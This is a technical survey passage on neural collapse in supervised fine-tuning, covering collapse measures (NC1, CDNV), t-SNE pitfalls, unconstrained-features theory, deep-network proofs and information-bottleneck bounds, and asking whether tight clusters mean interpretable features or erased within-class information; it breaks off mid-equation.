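# Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Make Representations More Interpretable or Only More Collapsed?

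## What tight clusters and interpretable features mean, and how each is measured

Supervised fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on labelled examples. Suppose a wildlife group takes an image model pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and fine-tunes it on a few thousand trail-camera pictures, each labelled "deer", "fox" or "badger". At each layer, the network computes a vector of activations for each picture, called the picture's *representation* at that layer. The group makes a two-dimensional plot of the representations from the last layer before the output, once for the original model and once for the fine-tuned one. The original model's representations form a loose cloud with deer mostly on one side, while the fine-tuned model's form three neat groups, one per label, with empty space between them.

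People read such a picture in two ways. On the *concept reading*, the network has learned to represent deer as one kind of thing and foxes as another, so its features should be cleaner than before. On the *erasure reading*, training has pulled the deer images together because keeping them apart doesn't help predict the labels. A deer at night and a deer at noon carry the same label, as do a fawn and an old stag, and the fine-tuned representation may have lost those differences. The groups look tidy on either reading, so tidiness alone can't show which one is right.

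Both readings have roots in research on *neural collapse*, a pattern in which, late in training, each class shrinks towards its mean and the means spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the pattern and listed "better interpretability" among its benefits. Their experiments measured accuracy on new images and resistance to small adversarial changes, both of which mostly improved as the collapse went on. The claim about interpretability rests on the simplicity of the final geometry. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, set out the worry on the other side: if every representation with a given label lands on one point, the labels alone determine the representations and the structure of the inputs drops out. (They go on to argue that real networks stop short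 of this.)

Any comparison also needs a starting point, because a pretrained model can already group inputs partly by meaning before it is trained on any labels. *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) examined networks after self-supervised pretraining, which uses no class labels and instead trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, assigning each training image to the class with the nearest mean representation was right about 41% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

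Supervised fine-tuning covers two kinds of training. For a classifier, the labels are class names from a fixed list, and training raises the correct class's score relative to the others. For a generative language model, the labelled examples are prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The right token depends on everything before it, so inputs with the same next token can still differ in ways that matter. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, finds that most of the variance in language models' representations is among inputs that share the same next token. Neural collapse was defined for classifiers, so applying results about classifiers to chatbots requires a separate argument.

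Neural collapse is unrelated to two other phenomena that are also called collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from *model collapse*, in which generative models fail because they train on generated output in a feedback loop. In self-supervised learning, "representation collapse" means that a network maps every input to the same output, which makes the output useless.

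### Probes, sparse autoencoders and four senses of "interpretable"

Most discussions of interpretability concern *features*, which are properties of the input that a representation encodes, usually as directions in the vector space. Researchers have two standard tools for finding them.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to test for one property. The wildlife group could label some of its pictures "day" or "night", train a probe on their representations, and test it on pictures held out from training. High accuracy would show that a linear boundary can separate day from night in the representation space, but not that the network uses the property for anything. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) contrasts probes with sparse autoencoders on the grounds that a probe needs labels for whatever it tests.

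That other tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, it takes a representation $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

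The encoder turns $x$ into a list of activations $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the matching dictionary directions, weighted by those activations, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary usually has more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Each entry is a *latent*. A common training objective is

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. (TopK SAEs drop the second term and simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations.) The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the hope is that single latents do so less. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and tries to say what they share.

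Latents don't always match concepts one to one. Klotz and colleagues list the known failures: one concept may split across several latents, a general latent may have gaps that more specialised latents fill, and two concepts that often occur together may merge into one latent. So a latent is only a candidate feature until someone checks it.

"Interpretable" then has at least four meanings, and fine-tuning could help with one and hurt another.

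**People can name the feature.** In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measure this directly by showing participants images that strongly activate a latent, with heat maps of where it activates. Some participants then click where they expect it to activate in a new image. Others write a short description, which the researchers score by how well it fits the images and how well it agrees with other people's descriptions. Asking people how confident they feel can't replace these tests, because the model whose features drew the highest confidence came last of six on the clicking task.

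**The feature matches a known concept.** This measure compares features with human annotations, such as "striped belly" on photographs of birds. Klotz and colleagues reduce each latent to on or off and compute its $F_1$ score against the annotation. The score falls when the latent misses cases of the concept or fires where the concept is absent. A concept can be split across several latents, so they also let a small group of latents stand for one concept. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The method is easy to apply once the annotations exist, but it can only find concepts that the annotators named. Colin and colleagues object to equating such a match with interpretability, since a feature can have one without the other.

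**The feature is faithful to what the network uses.** A latent that fires on most images of foxes may be responding to night-time grass instead. To catch this, Klotz and colleagues build pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and check that the latents matched to that attribute switch on or off with it. This shows what a latent responds to, but not whether the network's answer depends on it. Testing that requires changing the latent and watching the output, or at least estimating how much each latent contributes to a prediction, as Colin and colleagues do when they choose which features to show people.

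**The feature reveals something nobody was looking for.** Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their case for SAEs on this in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everybody knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not have guessed that it predicts clicks on a headline. They concede that simpler tools often work better for concepts known in advance. They describe an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no text tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the language model's own representations. This is to be expected, because a reconstruction holds less information than the original.

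The concept reading is most plausible for names and known concepts, since the labels taught "deer" and "fox" directly. The erasure reading matters most for discovery, because an SAE can find an unanticipated feature only if some variation corresponding to it survives in the representation. Whether it survives depends on the spread inside each cluster.

### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. During this "terminal phase" they tracked the last-layer representations. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the representation of example $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the mean of all the examples, and $K$ for the number of classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread:

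$$\Sigma_W = \text{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \text{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top.$$

$\Sigma_W$ records how examples scatter around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ how the class means scatter around the global mean. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

- **NC1, variability collapse.** Within-class scatter vanishes: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
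- **NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame.** The centred class means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine between every pair approaches $-1/(K-1)$, the widest equal spacing possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, four a regular tetrahedron.
- **NC3, self-duality.** The last layer's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
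- **NC4, nearest class centre.** The network's decision comes to coincide with picking the class whose mean is closest.

Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when those two hold exactly and the last layer is optimal for the representations (by least squares or maximum margin). The erasure reading depends almost entirely on NC1, because the other three properties describe the class means and the classifier, not the differences between members of the same class, such as two deer.

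*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree, with signs that appear before training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards. Researchers therefore need to measure how far it has progressed. Raw variance is unsuitable because it depends on scale. Shrinking every representation to a tenth of its size reduces $\Sigma_W$ a hundredfold without changing the shape of the clusters. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) notes the same gap in the definition: NC1 only requires within-class variance to go to zero, and variance *relative to the distance between classes* goes to zero only if the class means also stay apart, as NC2 says they do.

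Papyan and colleagues therefore measure within-class scatter against between-class scatter. Their measure, which the literature also calls NC1, is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist when the class means span fewer dimensions than the representation has. The pseudo-inverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions that the means do span and is zero along all the others.

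The main alternative comes from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. Their class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) compares two classes at a time:

$$\text{CDNV}(i,j) = \frac{\text{Var}_i + \text{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2}.$$

$\text{Var}_i$ is the mean squared distance of class $i$'s representations from their own mean. Averaging CDNV over all pairs of classes gives one number for the network. CDNV takes little compute because it needs only norms and no matrix inversion. For this reason, *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it as a substitute for NC1 when representations have many dimensions.

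### Two classes on which the measures disagree

Galanti and colleagues call their definition of collapse "essentially the same" as the original, and report that their experiments support this. The two measures can still give different results, as an example with four points in a plane shows.

Let the deer have mean $(1, 0)$ and the foxes mean $(-1, 0)$. Half the pictures in each class date from daytime and sit at height $+0.1$; the other half date from night and sit at height $-0.1$. Day and night are *subclasses* here, real groups inside a class that the training labels do not distinguish. The global mean is the origin, and

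$$\Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_B^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}$ is zero in every entry, so NC1 is exactly 0. All the within-class variation runs vertically, the class means differ only horizontally, and the pseudo-inverse counts only variance along the class-mean direction. CDNV includes the vertical part: each class has variance 0.01, the squared distance between the means is 4, and the result is $0.02/8 = 0.0025$. Meanwhile a probe on the second coordinate separates day from night without a single error. (Strictly, the NC1 *property* fails here, since $\Sigma_W$ isn't zero. Only the *measure* reports total collapse.)

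If we regroup the same four points by time of day, the day pictures have mean $(0, 0.1)$, the night pictures have mean $(0, -0.1)$, and each group has variance 1.

| Grouping | NC1 | CDNV | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer or fox | 0 | 0.0025 | 100% |
| Day or night | 0 | 25 | 100% |

NC1 is zero in both cases, but CDNV differs by a factor of ten thousand. This fits an observation by Ben-Shaul and colleagues that nearest class mean can recover several different groupings (as it recovers both here), but CDNV cannot be very small for all of them when they cut across each other. A tiny CDNV for the training labels is therefore evidence that any property cutting across those labels accounts for little of the variance, but it isn't evidence that the property is gone. However, this example has no noise, and without noise a probe can separate groups across any gap, however small.

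Leaving out the height increases an SAE's squared error by 0.01 per picture, out of a total variance of 1.01. With a sparsity penalty, training may well drop the height altogether, and the SAE would then have no latent for a distinction that a probe can recover perfectly.

This arrangement is not unusual. The means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, so NC1 leaves out at least 503 of the directions in a 512-dimensional representation. The two measures will agree when within-class variation is spread over the class-mean directions and the rest alike, which has to be checked case by case.

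### Average cosines and two-dimensional plots

Two other kinds of evidence turn up often in claims about cluster geometry, and both are weaker than they look.

One is the average cosine between class means. NC2 requires every cosine to approach $-1/(K-1)$, so it seems natural to average the cosines and see whether the average lands there. Abrahao shows that it has to. After centring, the class means $v_1, \dots, v_K$ sum to zero, hence

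$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \|v_k\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \langle v_j, v_k \rangle.$$

If every $v_k$ has the same length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$, and the second consists of $K(K-1)$ terms of the form $r^2\cos\theta_{jk}$. The average cosine is therefore exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever the network learned. For example, four class means $v, -v, w, -w$ of equal length have an average cosine of $-1/3$ even when $v$ and $w$ are almost parallel, in which case two pairs of classes nearly coincide and the means are far from forming a regular tetrahedron.

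Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the work, interpreting an average cosine of about $-0.10$ over ten categories (the ideal is $-0.111$) as the emergence of a simplex frame. Random groupings of the same data scored as well or better. This problem does not undermine the original evidence for NC2, because Papyan and colleagues tracked the spread of the cosines and their average absolute distance from $-1/(K-1)$, neither of which is small by construction.

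Abrahao reports a similar artifact with CDNV. A variant that divides by the fourth power of the distance appeared to show a 145-fold tightening from the smallest to the largest model in one family of language models. This variant depends on the scale of the vectors, and the larger model's longer vectors alone accounted for a factor of 64. The trend was flat or slightly reversed under the standard formula, so CDNV figures are hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

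The other weak kind of evidence is the wildlife group's plot. Such plots often come from t-SNE, a method that converts the distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane to keep those probabilities similar. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers can't recover the tightness of the original clusters from the plot. The probability that point $j$ is a neighbour of point $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)$, divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the possible plots don't change. But if the constant is large enough, all the points are nearly equidistant in the original space, and the clusters there have almost no separation.

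They state the result using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none, and it can be negative. For any dataset with a given clustering, there is an "impostor" dataset with exactly the same t-SNE plots but an arbitrarily small fraction of the original score. They built an impostor from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell apart from the original's. The impostor kept the order of each point's neighbours, so a plot can still give some indication of which pictures lie closest to each other, but not of how much closer they are.

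t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE doesn't show, even when its settings are tuned. So a loose cloud in the "before" plot doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacked the groups.

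## Theory: why training on labels pulls each class towards one point

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to an example's correct label. It has no term that rewards clustering. To be classified correctly, a deer picture only has to score higher as "deer" than as any other label, and the deer pictures could all do so while their representations stay spread out. Most explanations of why the representations cluster anyway use the *unconstrained features model*, a simplified theory that goes back to *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020).

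The model keeps the network's last layer and drops everything before it. Each training example gets a vector of its own, which the optimiser can move anywhere, as if it were one more weight. The photograph itself never enters. (The "features" in the name are whole representations, not single properties such as stripes.) Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, write the objective for $K$ classes of $n$ examples each as

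$$f(W,H,b)=\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c(Wh_{i,c}+b)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2,$$

$$\ell_c(z)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}-z_c.$$

$W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and biases, $H$ collects all the representations $h_{i,c}$, and $\ell_c$ is the cross-entropy for an example of class $c$ with scores $z$. The other terms penalise large values. Without them the problem would have no minimum, because once a classifier gets every example right, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss.

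Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for taking such a simplified model seriously. Large networks have enough parameters to map the training inputs to almost any set of vectors, so treating the vectors as free is plausible. The penalty on $H$ stands in for *weight decay*, the usual penalty on the squared size of all the network's weights, because small weights in the earlier layers also keep the representations small. When they trained real networks under each kind of penalty, collapse and accuracy were similar.

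### Averaging a class never raises the loss

Within-class collapse now takes only a few lines. Hold $W$ and $b$ fixed. The function $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is convex, subtracting $z_c$ leaves it convex, and the scores $Wh+b$ depend on $h$ linearly apart from a constant. The loss is therefore convex in $h$. Now replace every representation in class $c$ by the class mean $\mu_c$. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values:

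$$\ell_c(W\mu_c+b)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell_c(Wh_{i,c}+b).$$

The penalty falls as well, because

$$\sum_i\|h_{i,c}\|^2=n\|\mu_c\|^2+\sum_i\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c\|^2,$$

and averaging removes the last sum. The swap saves at least $\lambda_H/2$ times the total squared scatter within the class. That is more than zero unless the representations already agree, so no arrangement with any within-class variance can be optimal. A partial move helps too: by convexity, pulling every deer one per cent of the way towards the deer mean already lowers the objective. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, use the same averaging step on the network's output scores.

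The argument doesn't require equal class sizes or meaningful labels. The proof would be the same if the wildlife group had labelled its pictures by whether the date was odd or even.

Cross-entropy acts only on variation that changes the scores, while the penalty acts on all variation, however weakly. In the earlier example, the deer sat at $(1,\pm0.1)$ and the foxes at $(-1,\pm0.1)$, with the height marking day or night. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gives the same scores at any height, so cross-entropy does not depend on the height, and only the penalty removes the difference between day and night.

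### Why the class means form a simplex

Once each class sits at a single point, the remaining question is where the $K$ points go. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, give a short derivation. They place the classes at unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_K$ and show that the best classifier weights point the same way as these vectors. The loss is then

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\alpha(\langle u_j,u_c\rangle-1)}\Big),$$

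where $\alpha>0$ sets the scale of the weights. Every cosine between two classes adds to the loss, and it does so through an exponential. Because the exponential is convex, moving one rival class closer costs more than moving another away by the same amount saves. For a given total, equal cosines are best. A second use of Jensen's inequality evens things out across the classes, and what is left is smallest when the vectors sum to zero. Unit vectors that sum to zero always have an *average* cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, so once all the cosines are equal, each of them has this value. For three classes the cosine is $-1/2$ and the angle 120°. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle 96.4°. With a thousand classes the means are almost at right angles.

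Zhu and colleagues prove the combined result for the full objective. If the classes have equal sizes and the representation has at least $K$ dimensions, every global minimum has zero within-class variance, class means in a simplex, and classifier weights parallel to those means. (Very heavy penalties instead shrink everything to zero.) When the representation has more than $K$ dimensions, they also show that every local minimum is global, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a worse one. Gu and Shen (2024), in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K*, extend this to exactly $K$ dimensions. If the class sizes are unequal, each class still shrinks to a point, but the means need not form a simplex. For example, if the trail cameras photograph hundreds of deer and a handful of badgers, the best angles between the classes need not be equal.

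CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. At the exact optimum, where the class means form a simplex, the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean. A pretrained model may well have put cats near dogs, but this similarity disappears along with the differences among cats. A linear probe could still separate the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes, because a flat boundary can separate any set of a simplex's corners from the rest. But ten classes can be split into six and four in 210 ways, and the margin is the same for every split, so the geometry doesn't mark the animals as a more natural group than any other six classes.

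Zhu and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights to a simplex before training, so each class was assigned a corner arbitrarily. Accuracy was about the same as with trained weights.

However, the equal distances arise partly because the model leaves out the images. Without them, swapping the names "dog" and "truck" doesn't change the objective. In a real network, cats and dogs look alike, and separating them may take larger weights than separating cats from trucks. E and Wojtowytsch expect such trade-offs whenever a network can't choose its outputs for different examples independently. They consider three inputs on a line, where the outer two share a label and the middle one has a different label. A network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, does not in general give the outer two the same scores, although some networks of that kind would. E and Wojtowytsch conclude that the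 last layers can make a class uniform only if earlier layers have already arranged the inputs conveniently.

### Putting the inputs back

Recent proofs restore some of the missing network. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, were the first to prove within-class collapse for deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent. Their networks finish with at least two linear layers. Suppose the training error is close to zero. The last weight matrix then maps all deer to nearly the same output, so deer can differ only in directions that this matrix maps to zero, like the height in the four-point example. Weight decay closes the gap by pushing neighbouring linear layers towards *balance*,

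$$W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}\approx W_\ell W_\ell^\top,$$

which means that each layer's outputs lie in the directions that the next layer uses. Almost nothing is left in the directions that the last matrix maps to zero. The proof for gradient descent uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and needs a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, do without balanced weights. They study a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first layer, again under squared error, with weight decay and a small amount of noise in training. Wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the matrix of representations is close to

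$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,W(W^\top W)^{-1}Y,$$

where $Y$ is the matrix of labels, $W$ has one column per class, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Two deer have the same column in $Y$, hence nearly the same representation. This gives collapse within classes but not the simplex.

One of their experiments comes fairly close to fine-tuning. They took the last-layer representations of a pretrained image model and trained a small network on them to recognise three broad categories of CIFAR-100: aquatic mammals, large carnivores and people. Each category contains five original classes. NC1 fell together with the loss and ended at a small value, so the five classes in each category moved towards a common point because they shared a label. The pretrained weights stayed frozen, though, so the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning would have changed them.

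Neither proof covers the architectures that people usually fine-tune. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the global optima of those networks are approximately collapsed, and more tightly so as depth grows. The proof relies on residual connections, through which each block adds a change to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose the network has to move a representation by a total amount $a$. If $L$ blocks each contribute $a/L$, the sum of the squared weights is roughly

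$$L\cdot\left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^2=\frac{a^2}{L},$$

which goes to zero as $L$ grows. In a deep enough network, moving each training example to its ideal position costs almost nothing, and so the representations really are nearly free. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

This result holds for cross-entropy and squared error, with equal class sizes and constant weight decay, if each block has one linear layer. Ordinary transformer blocks have two linear layers after attention, and for these the proof requires the weight decay outside the last layer to fade as depth increases. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which the optimum doesn't collapse if the weight decay doesn't fade this way. They also assume that identical inputs have the same label, which rules out ordinary language-model pretraining, where the same context can continue in many ways. In their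 experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 passes through the data, deeper networks collapsed more.

### When depth favours other arrangements

Depth can also favour arrangements other than the simplex. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) still treats the representations as free variables but puts $L$ linear layers after them, with no residual connections and no weight decay. With $L=1$, training tends to the simplex. With two layers and at least six classes, or three or more layers and at least four classes, the simplex is still a local optimum, but some other arrangement is better.

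The reason is that a matrix of fixed norm can stretch its inputs more when it concentrates that norm in few directions. If every matrix has norm 1, the scores under the simplex have norm $(K-1)^{-L/2}$, whereas an arrangement that uses $r$ directions equally can reach $r^{-L/2}$. For ten classes, four layers and $r=2$, these are $1/81$ and $1/4$. The two-dimensional arrangement has narrower angles between the classes, but its scores are about twenty times larger for the same weight norms, and larger scores mean lower loss once the predictions are right.

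Garrod and colleagues find that, at infinite depth, the best arrangement among those already collapsed within classes spaces the class means evenly around a circle. This is a *softmax code*, the widest-margin arrangement available when a representation has too few dimensions for a simplex. With ten classes, neighbours are 36° apart and opposite classes are 180° apart, so the classes are not equidistant as they would be in a simplex. Neighbouring classes need not be similar concepts, because every order around the circle is equally good in the model and the cat could as easily be next to the truck as next to the dog.

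If depth favours such codes, the simplex should be rarer than it is. Garrod and colleagues show that width favours the simplex, because a very wide network with small random starting weights begins training by moving towards it. They suspect that residual connections also help. Súkeník and colleagues explain that these connections let the extra layers add nothing, so the optimum is again that of the shallow model. When Garrod and colleagues put extra fully connected layers on top of a residual network, the scores occupied fewer dimensions as they added layers and generally more as they widened the layers. Training a single new linear layer on top of a pretrained model should therefore tend towards the simplex, while a deep stack of plain layers may give a code with fewer dimensions. The argument from width applies less well to fine-tuning, since pretrained weights are not small and random.

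| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Free representations, equal class sizes, size penalties | Collapse within classes and a simplex at every global optimum |
| Jacot and colleagues | Two final linear layers, wide first layer, weight decay, low training error, balanced weights | Collapse within classes under gradient descent; the arrangement of the means needs further conditions |
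| Wu and Mondelli | Three layers, infinitely wide first layer, weight decay and noise, small loss and gradient | Collapse within classes |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Many residual blocks, equal class sizes, weight decay, consistent labels | Approximate collapse and near-ideal class means at global optima |
| Garrod and colleagues | Free representations, several plain linear layers, no weight decay, very long training | The simplex is often not the best arrangement |

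The erasure reading depends on collapse within classes, which is the more robust part of the theory. Wu and Mondelli cite a 2024 proof that, in a nonlinear version of the free-representation model with several layers and weight decay, the class means in the best solutions no longer form a simplex, but the variance within each class is still zero.

### From the optimum to a short fine-tuning run

Training tends towards an optimum, but a fine-tuning run may stop long before reaching it. In the four-point example, the height is zero at the optimum. The classifier doesn't use the height, so each step of plain gradient descent on the unconstrained features model multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda_H$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\lambda_H=0.0005$ and $\eta=0.05$, the weight decay and initial step size Zhu and colleagues used to train their networks, the height falls from 0.1 to about 0.0975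 after 1,000 steps and takes nearly 28,000 steps to halve. Real training penalises weights instead of representations and often uses momentum, so these numbers don't predict how fast a real network would change. But they show that a distinction that disappears at the optimum can be almost unchanged at the end of a short run.

Training removes variation that changes the scores faster than variation that doesn't, but the gradient that removes it shrinks as the model fits the labels. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. With two classes, an example whose correct label gets 99% probability produces a gradient one-fiftieth as large as it did at 50%. If a pretrained model confidently separates deer from foxes after a few passes through the data, the remaining gradient does little to bring its representations of deer closer together.

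Wu and Mondelli's theorem looks more useful here because it applies to any point with a small loss and gradient, not just to the optimum. But its error term contains the squared gradient norm divided by the fourth power of the weight decay. With the weight decay of $10^{-4}$ used in their experiments, the bound guarantees nothing until the gradient norm falls below roughly $10^{-8}$. The theorem explains why collapse occurs but does not predict how much of it a given run will produce.

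The theory is even weaker evidence about concepts. A model without inputs treats a label such as "deer" the same as an arbitrary one, and Zhu and colleagues found that large networks collapse even when trained on random labels. The construction by Súkeník and colleagues does include inputs, but it moves the training examples into place one at a time and works for any labels, as long as identical inputs share the same one. E and Wojtowytsch ask whether collapse is desirable or merely optimal for a network flexible enough to fit anything.

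Whether a collapsed network does well on new pictures depends on the data. Wu and Mondelli prove that when a linear boundary separates each class from the rest with a clear margin, collapse on the training set occurs alongside a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows. *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling's 2024 analysis of shallow networks, also covers noisier data. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises it as showing that when the signal is weak, the training classes can collapse while the network generalises poorly. The wildlife group could therefore get the same three tight clusters from a network that recognises deer and from one that has memorised which training pictures had the label.

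## Theory: what information a tight cluster can still carry

At the exact optimum of the unconstrained features model, all deer have the same representation, so nothing computed from it can tell a deer at noon from a deer at night. A network that stops short of the optimum can still keep this information. In the four-point example, weight decay shrinks the height of $\pm0.1$ that marks day or night, but never to zero. Even when the height is down to 0.001, a probe can multiply it by 100 and separate day from night as well as before.

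Without noise, training deletes a distinction only if it makes two representations exactly equal. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this almost never happens when the activation function is strictly monotone, like tanh. For nearly any setting of the weights, such a network gives different inputs different representations, even if the difference is minute. (The common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, can delete a difference exactly.)

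*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language models with smooth activation functions. The difference between two prompts' representations is a function of the weights, and it is zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability one. A gradient step can distort a region of weight space but can't shrink it to zero volume, so the two representations still differ with probability one after any finite number of steps. Fine-tuning all the weights only adds more steps, so the argument should cover it too.

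They also compared the representations of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the representations inside GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens at each position until the model's representation matched. This requires the model and the representation at every position, so it doesn't imply that a linear probe or an SAE could find the difference between two prompts. The theorem also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned no concepts. The erasure reading depends on how much of a distinction survives when there is some noise.

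### Why the information bottleneck needs noise

*Mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Its unit here is the nat, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The *information bottleneck* is a proposal about what a good representation $Z$ of an input $X$ with label $Y$ should do, namely minimise

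$$I(Z;X)-\beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the label is worth. The ideal $Z$ keeps what predicts the label and drops the rest. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argued that networks must compress their inputs in this way to generalise from a finite sample. Later experiments seemed to show the compression happening late in training.

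Goldfeld and colleagues found that those experiments had tracked clustering rather than $I(Z;X)$. In a noiseless network with strictly monotone activations, $I(Z;X)$ is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, so training can't reduce it. The experiments had sorted each neuron's activations into bins, and the binned quantity falls when representations move close enough together to share bins.

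Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron so that the information could change during training. In their smallest example, one tanh neuron learns to separate the inputs $-3$, $-1$ and $1$ from $3$. With noise of 0.01, the information rises as the four outputs spread apart, then drops twice as the outputs for the first three inputs merge. With much larger noise, those three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rises. Whether training appears to discard information therefore depends on the noise level.

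They also trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits. Training separated the classes in its fully connected layers. Yet when they recorded only whether each hidden neuron was positive or negative, nearly every one of 10,000 images still had a unique pattern.

### A limit set by within-class variance

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turn the link between clustering and information into a bound. Let $h(X)$ be the representation, $B$ the length of the longest representation the network can produce, and $\tilde h = h/B$. Add Gaussian noise of relative size $s$ in every direction, so that $Z = h(X) + B\,E$ with $E \sim N(0, s^2\,\mathrm{Id})$. The information in $Z$ about the input beyond the label is then at most

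$$I(Z;X\mid Y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2s^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde h(X)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde h(X)\mid Y]\big\|^2 ,$$
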